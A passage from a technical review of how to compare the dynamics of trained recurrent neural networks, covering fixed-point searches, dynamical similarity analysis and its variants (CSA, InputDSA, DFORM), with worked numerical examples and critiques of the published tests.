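Part of the agreement in the memory task comes from the task itself. Eight resting states are the most direct way to hold eight different outputs, so finding them adds little to knowing that the networks answer correctly. The saddles and the links between fixed points are more informative because the required outputs do not specify them.

The selection of networks also made the graphs more likely to agree. The method can compare only graphs with equal numbers of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded networks that did not have the most common number. These were under 10% of the population, but they were the most likely to have a different topology. The lack of clusters by architecture also does not by itself show that the graphs are similar, because they could vary as much within each architecture as between architectures.

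SVCCA separated the architectures, and whether that was an error depends on what counts as the same algorithm. Suppose one network stores the three bits equally strongly, while another stores one bit at three times the strength of the others. Like the stretched neuron in the earlier counterexample, this difference would lower CKA between the two sets of memories but leave SVCCA at 1, so it cannot explain the separation. The networks must also have differed in ways that a linear map cannot undo, perhaps in the paths between memories or in their response to pulses. The separation was an error if the algorithm consists only of the memories and the transitions between them, but it may have been correct if the algorithm also includes the paths.

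### Missed points, slow points and changing inputs

A numerical search can miss fixed points. Sussillo and Barak found 26 for the three-bit memory, but this list must be incomplete because the total number is odd. Their equations for this network have no constant terms, and tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), so reversing the sign of a fixed point gives another fixed point. Fixed points therefore come in pairs, except for the one where every neuron is at zero.

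A theorem from topology suggests that more are missing. In a network like this one, where the state always moves inwards from far away, if no fixed point is borderline, those with an even number of unstable directions outnumber those with an odd number by exactly one. The one-bit memory satisfies this rule, with two stable points (zero unstable directions) and one saddle. Three independent copies of it would have 27 fixed points, 14 even and 13 odd. The published count is 10 even and 16 odd, so at least seven even ones are missing.

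The fixed points that the search missed may not matter to how the network works. The search started from states that the network visits, so it is more likely to miss points far from those states. But a comparison that first requires networks to have equal numbers of fixed points can give a wrong result if the search finds a larger share of them in one network than in another.

Slow points raise the opposite problem, because tiny changes can create or destroy a fixed point without much effect on behaviour. Sussillo and Barak give an example with two variables and an adjustable constant a. The system has two fixed points at a = −0.01. They are gone at a = 0.01, but the state still slows to a speed of about 0.007 near where they were. These two systems would get different labels under a strict topological scheme, although they may be indistinguishable over a short task.

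The same issue arose in a network of 100 neurons trained to average its last two input pulses. It stored the two values on a plane of slow points that contained only two true fixed points. The state drifted visibly along the plane over 1,000 seconds, but a normal trial lasted only about 30 seconds. The cutoff for q determines whether the network is described as having two fixed points or a plane of memories.

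Inputs that vary in time weaken the label further. For the memory and integration tasks, Maheswaranathan and colleagues set the pulses and the noisy streams to zero before they searched for fixed points, so the resulting map describes how the network behaves without input. In the two-neuron memory, doubling the input weight from 3 to 6 leaves every fixed point and eigenvalue unchanged, but a pulse of 0.4 now flips the stored bit, which it did not do before. During integration, the network receives new input at every step, so it is never in the condition that the map describes. Maheswaranathan and colleagues partly addressed this by testing how the linear rule responds to a single input. Sussillo and Barak left the analysis of changing inputs to later work.

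### One task, several dynamical solutions

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, found that training can produce different dynamics even when only the random starting weights differ. They first trained 10,000 two-neuron networks to move from one given state to another in a fixed time. Some networks settled at a stable point near the target, some entered a repeating loop (a limit cycle), and others passed through the target on their way back to zero.

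They then trained 400 vanilla networks of 20 to 50 neurons on each of three tasks. In interval reproduction, the network receives two pulses and must produce a third after waiting as long as the gap between the first two. One network used a single path through its states to time both intervals. The first pulse started a countdown from the longest interval in the training data, and the second moved the state back to an earlier point on the path. Without a second pulse, the network still produced an output at the end of the countdown. Another network followed a nearly circular path after the first pulse and moved to a separate region after the second. If no second pulse came, it kept circling.

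These tasks depend on how the state moves between resting points, so fixed points alone do not describe the solutions. Turner and colleagues simulated each network for a long time under various inputs and built a graph from the states it visited. They merged states that had the same output, past and future into a single node. For interval reproduction, 93% of the 400 networks had one of four graphs. On a task of comparing the sizes of two pulses, some networks stored the first pulse with slow points and others with limit cycles.

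Architecture influenced which solution a network learned but did not determine it. The most common solution among GRUs on interval reproduction did not appear in any of the 400 vanilla networks, but other solutions appeared in vanilla networks, GRUs and LSTMs alike.

Turner and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict between their results and those of Maheswaranathan and colleagues to the choice of tasks and to their own use of unexpected inputs. When they examined context-dependent integration, they too found only differences of degree. They suggest that the earlier tasks constrain a network more because they require an informative output at every step, while their own tasks require one only at the end.

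The interval networks would make a good test for similarity scores because some networks with the same architecture give the same outputs on the training inputs but time the intervals differently. But the two most common types would have to count as one, because they behave similarly until after the output pulse. Turner and colleagues could partly predict a network's type from its activity on training inputs, using features they chose for each task rather than a general similarity score.

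In a larger study, *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), Huang, Singh and colleagues examined what makes solutions vary. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, with 50 seeds per condition, and used DSA to compare their dynamics. They also compared the networks' weights, after matching neurons, and their errors on trials longer than those in training.

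| What increased | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights | Variation in errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | fell | rose | fell |
| How much training reshaped internal features | fell | rose | rose |
| Network width | fell | fell | fell |
| Penalties favouring sparse or low-rank weights | fell | fell | fell |

On average, DSA distances between networks were about ten times as large as distances between two samples of activity from the same network. This held for the memory task too, even though Huang and colleagues describe its solutions as having the expected set of fixed points. The same-network distances measure only sampling noise, so the larger distances between networks do not show that the networks used different algorithms. The networks may approach the same memories at different speeds. SVCCA distances did not consistently follow the pattern in the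 table. Huang and colleagues expected this, because SVCCA ignores the order of the states.

Ordinary training may also explore only some of the possible solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes networks trained with a penalty whenever a linear map could predict their activity from that of earlier networks. The new networks solved classic neuroscience tasks by storing information in patterns of activity that changed over time, rather than in fixed-point attractors or slow regions. Low linear predictivity did accompany a different dynamical solution in this case, but the penalty had forced the score down, so the result does not show how often a low score indicates a different solution in networks trained without the penalty.

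Networks trained on other tasks also vary. In *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023), only some networks represented numbers by the timing of an oscillation. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks with adaptive time constants* (2026) reports several internal structures among networks trained on the same task with the same objective.

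### Different mechanisms with the same fixed point

Two networks can have identical fixed points and still work differently. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, study linear networks that receive a number and must output it after a delay. One solution holds the number in a single direction that decays very slowly. Another passes it along a chain of neurons that amplifies it just in time for the output. Ordinary training tends to find the first solution. Penalising large weights also favours the first, while penalising activity favours the second.

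Strictly speaking, both solutions have the same single fixed point, a stable one at zero. A search that accepts slow points would tell them apart, because only the first has a line of them. Eigenvalues reveal the slow direction but not the amplification. In the shortest possible chain, one neuron receives the number and drives a second, which gives the output:

rate of change of first = −first

rate of change of second = −second + 10 × first.

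If the first neuron starts at 1, the second rises to 3.7 before it falls, even though both eigenvalues are −1, which suggests that everything decays. Starting the first neuron at 0.27 times a number makes the output equal that number after one unit of time. The connection strength of 10 doesn't affect the eigenvalues, so detecting the amplification requires the whole matrix.

Similarity scores do even worse when computed from the networks' states at a single moment. In a noise-free linear network that starts at zero, the state at any time after the input arrives is a fixed vector multiplied by the number. Two such states differ only by rotation and scale. Linear CKA, linear predictivity and SVCCA are therefore all 1, and Procrustes distance between the normalised matrices is 0, whenever both states are non-zero. A comparison can distinguish holding a number from amplifying it only if it includes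 how the state changes over time.

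## Scores that compare dynamics, tested on known dynamics

Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) compares how two networks' states change from one step to the next, so it could in principle distinguish holding a number from amplifying it. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced it mainly for recurrent networks. Their standard for equal dynamics is topological conjugacy. Two systems with update rules f and g are conjugate if some continuous one-to-one relabelling φ of the states, with a continuous inverse, satisfies

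φ(f(x)) = g(φ(x)) for every state x.

For two systems to be conjugate, updating a state and then relabelling it must give the same result as relabelling it and then updating it. Conjugate systems have the same number of fixed points, though possibly in different places.

### How DSA works

DSA has five steps:

1. Record each network's states at equal time intervals.
2. Stack delayed copies, so that each entry holds the state at time t together with the states at t − τ, t − 2τ and so on.
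3. Keep the r strongest directions of the stacked states and rescale them to equal variance (whitening). Call the result v(t). The number r must be the same for both networks.
4. Use linear regression to find a matrix A for each network such that v(t + 1) ≈ A v(t).
5. Search for the rotation or reflection C that brings the two matrices closest together:

d = min over C of ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖.

C appears twice because the new axes apply to both the rule's input state and its output state. Ostrow and colleagues also use the angle between the two matrices as the distance, which ranges from 0 to π.

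The delays are there because a linear rule on the current state alone is too simple. It cannot, for example, have exactly eight fixed points. According to Koopman operator theory, any nonlinear system becomes linear if one tracks every function of its state instead of the state itself. There are infinitely many such functions, so delayed copies stand in for some of them. Delays also help when an experimenter can record only some of the neurons, because earlier values of the recorded neurons carry information about the unrecorded ones.

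DSA does not pair the states of one network with those of the other, so the recordings can differ in length and number of trials. No general formula gives the best C, and a numerical search may miss it.

### Rotations and stretched axes, worked here

The distances in this subsection follow from the formula and do not come from a published source.

In a simple example, two systems have two neurons each, and the state turns by 10 degrees per step in the first and 30 degrees in the second. No change of axes makes these rotations equal, and the distance between them is 2√2 · sin(10°) ≈ 0.49. The systems do differ, since the first returns to its starting state after 36 steps and the second after 12.

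Now take a system that turns by 90 degrees per step, and write the same system in coordinates that stretch the first axis by 2. The matrices are

A₁ = [0, −1; 1, 0] and A₂ = [0, −2; ½, 0],

with a semicolon between the rows. The distance is √(2 + 4.25 − 5) = 1.12. On these raw matrices, one system in two coordinate systems looks more than twice as different as two rotations of different speed.

Delays can remove this error. If the state in the original coordinates is (x, y), the stretched state is (2x, y) and the one before it is (2y, −x). Stacking the two gives (2x, y, 2y, −x), whose squared length is 5(x² + y²), which stays constant. The ellipse has become a circle, and the rule on it is again a rotation by 90 degrees. Slower rotations need delays that span more steps.

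Whitening also removes the error, and it works for any invertible linear change of coordinates if the two recordings cover corresponding states. But it also makes the fitted rule depend on which states the recordings cover. Suppose the activities of two neurons shrink by factors of 0.5 and 0.9 per step. In one recording the activities are uncorrelated, and in another they have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8. The update rule is the same in both recordings, but the matrices fitted after whitening are 0.42 apart.

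A third option is to compare only the eigenvalues, which stay the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates. Ostrow and colleagues prove that DSA reduces to such a comparison in special cases.

| Pair | Raw matrices | After whitening | Eigenvalues only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations by 10 and 30 degrees | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Rotation by 90 degrees, plain and stretched axes | 1.12 | 0 | 0 |
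| One decaying system, uncorrelated and correlated states | 0 | 0.42 | 0 |

Comparing eigenvalues gives the best answer for all three pairs, but it cannot distinguish the amplifying chain of two neurons in the previous section from two unconnected neurons that decay at the same rate. Ostrow and colleagues mention that C could be any invertible matrix if an experimenter only wants to detect conjugacy. That version gives 0 for the stretched rotation, but also for the chain compared with the unconnected neurons, because C can make the connection between the neurons arbitrarily weak.

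### The original tests against Procrustes distance

To check that each step of DSA matters, Ostrow and colleagues first compared a vanilla network with a GRU, both trained to produce sine waves. Procrustes distance, Procrustes distance with delays, and DSA without delays all rated the two networks as different. Only the full DSA method rated them as highly similar.

They then trained 240 networks on the three-bit memory task, with four architectures, two activation functions and two learning rates. Procrustes distances grouped the networks by architecture and by activation function. DSA distances were close to zero, and a classifier using them predicted a network's architecture or activation function only slightly better than chance.

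This test checks only whether DSA groups networks with the same dynamics, not whether it separates networks with different dynamics. The label "same dynamics" comes from the 2019 comparison of fixed points rather than from mapping these 240 networks. Whether the distances are "close to zero" depends on what they are compared with, since Huang, Singh and colleagues later found that DSA distances between such networks were well above sampling noise.

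A second test used three simple systems that neuroscientists have proposed as models of deciding between two options. The first has two stable fixed points, the second has a line of them, and the third has only one. Ostrow and colleagues simulated 100 versions of each with random parameters and added noise. They adjusted the inputs to the second and third systems so that all three followed the same path when averaged over trials. Procrustes distance could not separate the systems, but a classifier based on DSA separated them almost perfectly.

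The researchers wrote the equations, so the type of each system is certain. They also varied the parameters within each type, which tests whether a measure groups systems of the same type as well as whether it separates different types. The comparison with Procrustes distance is less fair. Procrustes distance received only the averages, which the inputs had made identical, so it could not distinguish the types. DSA received single noisy trials, whose deviations from the average still follow each system's dynamics.

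The other tests used a ring attractor, a model of how the brain tracks the direction of the head. The position of a bump of activity on a ring of neurons represents the direction. Ostrow and colleagues simulated the bump as it circled the ring, then passed every neuron's activity through increasingly steep S-shaped functions. This changes the shape of the activity but not the system that produced it. The DSA distance from the least deformed version stayed between 0.05 and 0.12, while Procrustes distance grew.

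For the opposite test, Ostrow and colleagues removed neurons from the ring until it became a line with two ends. A parameter α ran from 0 (clearly a line) to 1 (an intact ring). The DSA distance from the network at α = 0 stayed near 0 until α reached about 0.9, then jumped almost to π/2. Strictly, every network with α below 1 is a line, so the jump came early. They had expected this because of the noise. A ring with a tiny gap may behave much like a closed one, which is the same difficulty as with slow points.

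They also applied DSA to networks during training, treating each training step as a time step, so the known rule is the learning rule. In 88.5% of cases, a classifier based on DSA distances correctly identified which of four learning rules had trained an image network, compared with about 55% for an earlier linear classifier.

### Faster versions of the same comparison

Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025), in *Fast dynamical similarity analysis*, keep DSA's distance but choose r automatically and search for C in three new ways. They tested the search methods on pairs of random matrices that differ only by a rotation, so the true distance is 0. Their best method, Landing, found a distance below 0.001 clearly more often than the original search did. Two networks may therefore get a positive DSA distance only because the search stopped too soon.

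On the ring, the new versions gave the same pattern as DSA and ran at least 15 times faster. Their distances barely changed with the deformation but rose sharply as the line closed into a ring, starting at an α of about 0.7. The rise was visible at all four noise levels that Behrad and colleagues tried. A faster alternative, which compares only eigenvalues, responded less to the closing of the ring and lost more of its sensitivity as noise increased.

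Behrad and colleagues also built two nonlinear systems with identical eigenvalues but different eigenvectors. Their versions of DSA separated simulations of the two, while the eigenvalue method did poorly, and they count this as an advantage of DSA. But the plain and stretched rotations also have identical eigenvalues and different eigenvectors, and they are the same system in different coordinates. If a linear system's eigenvalues are all different, they determine the system up to a change of coordinates. Whether DSA was right to separate the two nonlinear systems therefore depends on their nonlinear terms, or on whether the researcher counts a change of coordinates as a real difference.

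### Systems that are equal by construction

*Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) argues that DSA is not a valid test of conjugacy. Relabelling the states often changes the matrix A in a way that is not a rotation, so DSA can miss conjugate systems. It can also match systems that are not conjugate, because many rotations of A do not correspond to any relabelling.

Their example of a false match uses two systems whose states are infinite sequences of symbols, and each update shifts the sequence by one place. One system has two symbols and the other has three. In the exact, infinite-dimensional linear description, a rotation turns one system's rule into the other's. But the systems are not conjugate, because a shift leaves two sequences unchanged in the first system and three in the second (one for each symbol, repeated forever).

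For missed matches, Godara and colleagues ran experiments. They started from the logistic map, x → kx(1 − x), which settles to a fixed point at k = 2 and is chaotic at k = 4. They took ten values of k and made a twin of each system by relabelling its states with

h(x) = x + θ sin(πx).

Each twin is conjugate to its original, so replacing originals with twins should leave the pattern of distances among the ten systems unchanged. This experiment used linear rules fitted to a fixed set of sine and cosine functions instead of delays. As θ rose to 0.3, the correlation between the DSA distances before and after the replacement fell below 0.5.

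DSA normally uses delays, so a repeat of the test used 100 delays on a simpler system, in which a number's distance from ½ shrinks by a constant factor at each step. A wavy relabelling produced the twins. The distance between a system and its twin should always be 0, but the DSA distance, divided by the square root of r, rose to between 0.5 and 0.8 as the waves grew stronger. Keeping more directions did not remove the discrepancy.

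This seems to contradict the ring test, in which DSA was insensitive to a nonlinear deformation. The ring may have been an easy case because a bump that circles at constant speed makes every neuron's activity periodic. The S-shaped function changes the form of each wave but not its period, and whitening removes differences in the strength of the wave's components. In a decaying system, nothing similar offsets the deformation, as the distance of 0.42 in the table above shows.

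Godara and colleagues propose an alternative, conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA). It tries candidate relabellings, calculates how each would change the matrix, and keeps the one that best matches the two systems. On the delayed recordings, the CSA distance between twins never exceeded about 0.08. But the researchers had supplied a family of candidates that included the true relabelling, which nobody would know for two trained networks. As with causal abstraction, the result depends on which alignments the experimenter allows, which Godara and colleagues acknowledge.

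### Noisy attractors

Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, compared DSA with CKA and Procrustes distance on the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system with three variables. They made two copies of one stretch of its path, added different random noise to each, and then lowered the noise in steps. A score that responds only to the underlying system should stay constant as the noise changes.

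In a further test, one copy also contained a second stretch of Lorenz path, which faded along with the noise. Guilhot and colleagues expected dissimilarity to fall linearly, and measured how well a straight line fit the scores.

| Test | DSA | CKA | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in dissimilarity as noise fell (lower is better) | 0.017 | 0.045 | 0.039 |
| Fit of a straight line as the second path faded, R² (higher is better) | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

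They call DSA's advantage "very slight", and even that may overstate it. DSA also changed less than the other scores when the second path faded, which a score should reflect. So DSA may be steadier under noise partly because it responds less to all changes. It also stayed furthest from 0 when the copies were most alike.

Guilhot and colleagues call the decrease in noise linear, but also say they reduced it by 50% each time. If the levels were 100%, 50% and 25%, a score exactly proportional to the noise level would have an R² of only 0.96 on the straight-line test.

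### Networks trained on parts of a task

Guilhot and colleagues then turned to trained recurrent networks. In the compound task, a network receives two streams of numbers, waits through a delay and indicates which stream was weaker. The task's parts include waiting before answering and choosing the weaker option instead of the stronger. Driscoll and colleagues (2024) had mapped fixed points in networks trained on such tasks and found that the dynamics for a compound task combine the dynamics for its parts.

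Guilhot and colleagues used this finding to predict how similar networks trained on different schedules should be to one that had learned the compound task freely. They trained 72 networks on each schedule and compared only networks with the same settings.

| Training schedule | Predicted distance from a freely trained network |
|---|---|
| None | largest |
| Some parts first, then the compound task with only the input weights free to change | intermediate |
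| All parts first, then the compound task | smallest |
| Compound task only, with only the input weights free to change | no prediction |

DSA distances followed this order, but CKA and Procrustes distance did not separate the schedules. This is the clearest published case in which DSA succeeds on trained networks where scores that ignore time fail.

Still, the expected order is an inference. It relies on fixed points that other researchers mapped in other networks, and on the assumption that training on more of the parts brings the final dynamics closer. It ranks degrees of similarity and does not identify which pairs run the same algorithm. An untrained network does not do the task at all, so a score can place it furthest away without being sensitive to mechanism. The informative comparison is therefore between partial and full pretraining.

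In a follow-up, Guilhot and colleagues compared networks at six stages of training to test whether larger distances went with larger gaps in accuracy. Only DSA distances showed this relationship, which accounted for just 12% of the variance. They treat accuracy as a stand-in for the computation because they argue that such simple tasks do not allow several correct strategies. Turner and colleagues' results make that doubtful, because their networks solved a similarly simple task in different ways.

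The same experiment on Mamba, a newer architecture that also carries a state from step to step, did not give the predicted order. Partly pretrained networks were closer to the freely trained ones than fully pretrained networks were. Guilhot and colleagues suggest that Mamba barely changes its internal dynamics when it learns a simple task, and describe this as exploratory. But they had used the order to validate DSA on the other networks, so only an independent analysis of the Mamba networks could show whether the networks or the score caused the unexpected result.

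### Modular arithmetic in time

Recurrent networks can do modular arithmetic with an oscillation. In *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic*, each network received three pulses, each standing for 0, 1 or 2, and had to report whether their sum was divisible by 3. In one solution, the phase code, the network's state moves steadily around a circle, and each pulse shifts it forwards or backwards. The size of the shift depends on the pulse's number and very little on when it arrives. The shifts add up, so the final position gives the remainder. This resembles the Clock, which also adds angles.

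Other networks solved the task differently:

- **Hexagon.** Six stable points form a ring, and pulses move the state round it.
- **Lattice.** Stable points form a grid, and each number moves the state in its own direction.
- **Line.** Stable points lie in a row, and pulses move the state along it.
- **Star.** The state oscillates quickly and ends in one of nine clusters instead of three.

The researchers computed DSA distances between 90 networks and plotted them on a two-dimensional map. The phase-code network lies in a region of its own, but the evidence that DSA separates the solutions is weak. The researchers marked only five networks by solution, one of each kind, so readers cannot tell whether networks with the same solution lie together, and they gave no measure of separation. The networks also differed in activation function, noise and time constant, so some of the distances may reflect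 these settings. The time constant, which affects how fast a state changes, ranged from 20 to 200 milliseconds.

DSA might not score well even with a complete set of labels. Suppose two networks both use a phase code, but one completes a cycle in 36 steps and the other in 12. They turn by 10 and 30 degrees per step, which are the rotations that DSA places 0.49 apart. This distance is correct under conjugacy, but it is an error if the speed of the oscillation is an implementation detail, like the frequency of a Clock.

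### Separating a network from its inputs

DSA also leaves out how pulses shift the state, which is how a phase code computes a sum. It fits only a rule for how one state follows another. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues point out that DSA may misjudge two similar systems when different inputs drive them.

A single neuron is enough to show the effect. (The numbers are worked here.) Let its activity follow

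x(t + 1) = 0.5 x(t) + u(t),

where u is the input. If the input is random at every step, a regression of each state on the previous one recovers the factor 0.5. If the input changes slowly, so that each value is 0.8 times the last plus noise, the regression gives 0.93. The neuron is the same, but it appears to have a much longer memory. Adding one delay recovers two factors, 0.5 and 0.8, without showing which belongs to the neuron and which to the input.

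The remedy is to include the input in the regression. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *InputDSA*, describe a version of DSA that separates a system's own dynamics from the effects of its input. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) applies it to recurrent networks that serve as memory for game-playing and control agents. The fitted rule is

v(t + 1) = A v(t) + B u(t),

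where A describes the network and B describes how inputs enter it. In the example above, this gives A = 0.5 for both kinds of input. InputDSA then compares how an input moves the state over the following steps, which depends on both matrices, and reports one distance for the state dynamics and one for the inputs.

This also addresses a gap in fixed-point maps, which miss the doubled input weight in the two-neuron memory. That weight would appear in B. However, with a single B, an input has the same effect in every state. In a phase code, a pulse has to push the state in a different direction at each point of the circle, so the fit would need delays or other functions of the state to capture it.

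### Aligning systems with nonlinear maps

*DFORM* (Chen, Vedovati and colleagues, 2024) compares two models without linear approximations. It trains a smooth, nearly one-to-one map from the trajectories of one model to those of the other, then measures how much their rules of motion still differ under that map. Unlike CSA, it does not require a short list of candidate relabellings.

DFORM also uses a looser standard than conjugacy, called orbital equivalence. The map has to match the paths and their direction but not the speed along them, so two phase codes that differ only in the speed of their oscillation could count as the same. In some tests of causal abstraction, flexible maps made almost any algorithm fit. DFORM's map is more constrained because it must match the direction of motion around every state, so it cannot turn a system with one fixed point into one with three. For such pairs,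 *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (2025) treats the remaining mismatch as a continuous measure of how far apart the systems are.

Chen and colleagues found that models trained on a standard neuroscience task had dynamics that looked functionally similar, even though their attractors visibly differed. A strict comparison of fixed points would label these models as different. But if the models' states rarely go near the differing attractors during the task, the DFORM score may describe the computation better than that label does.
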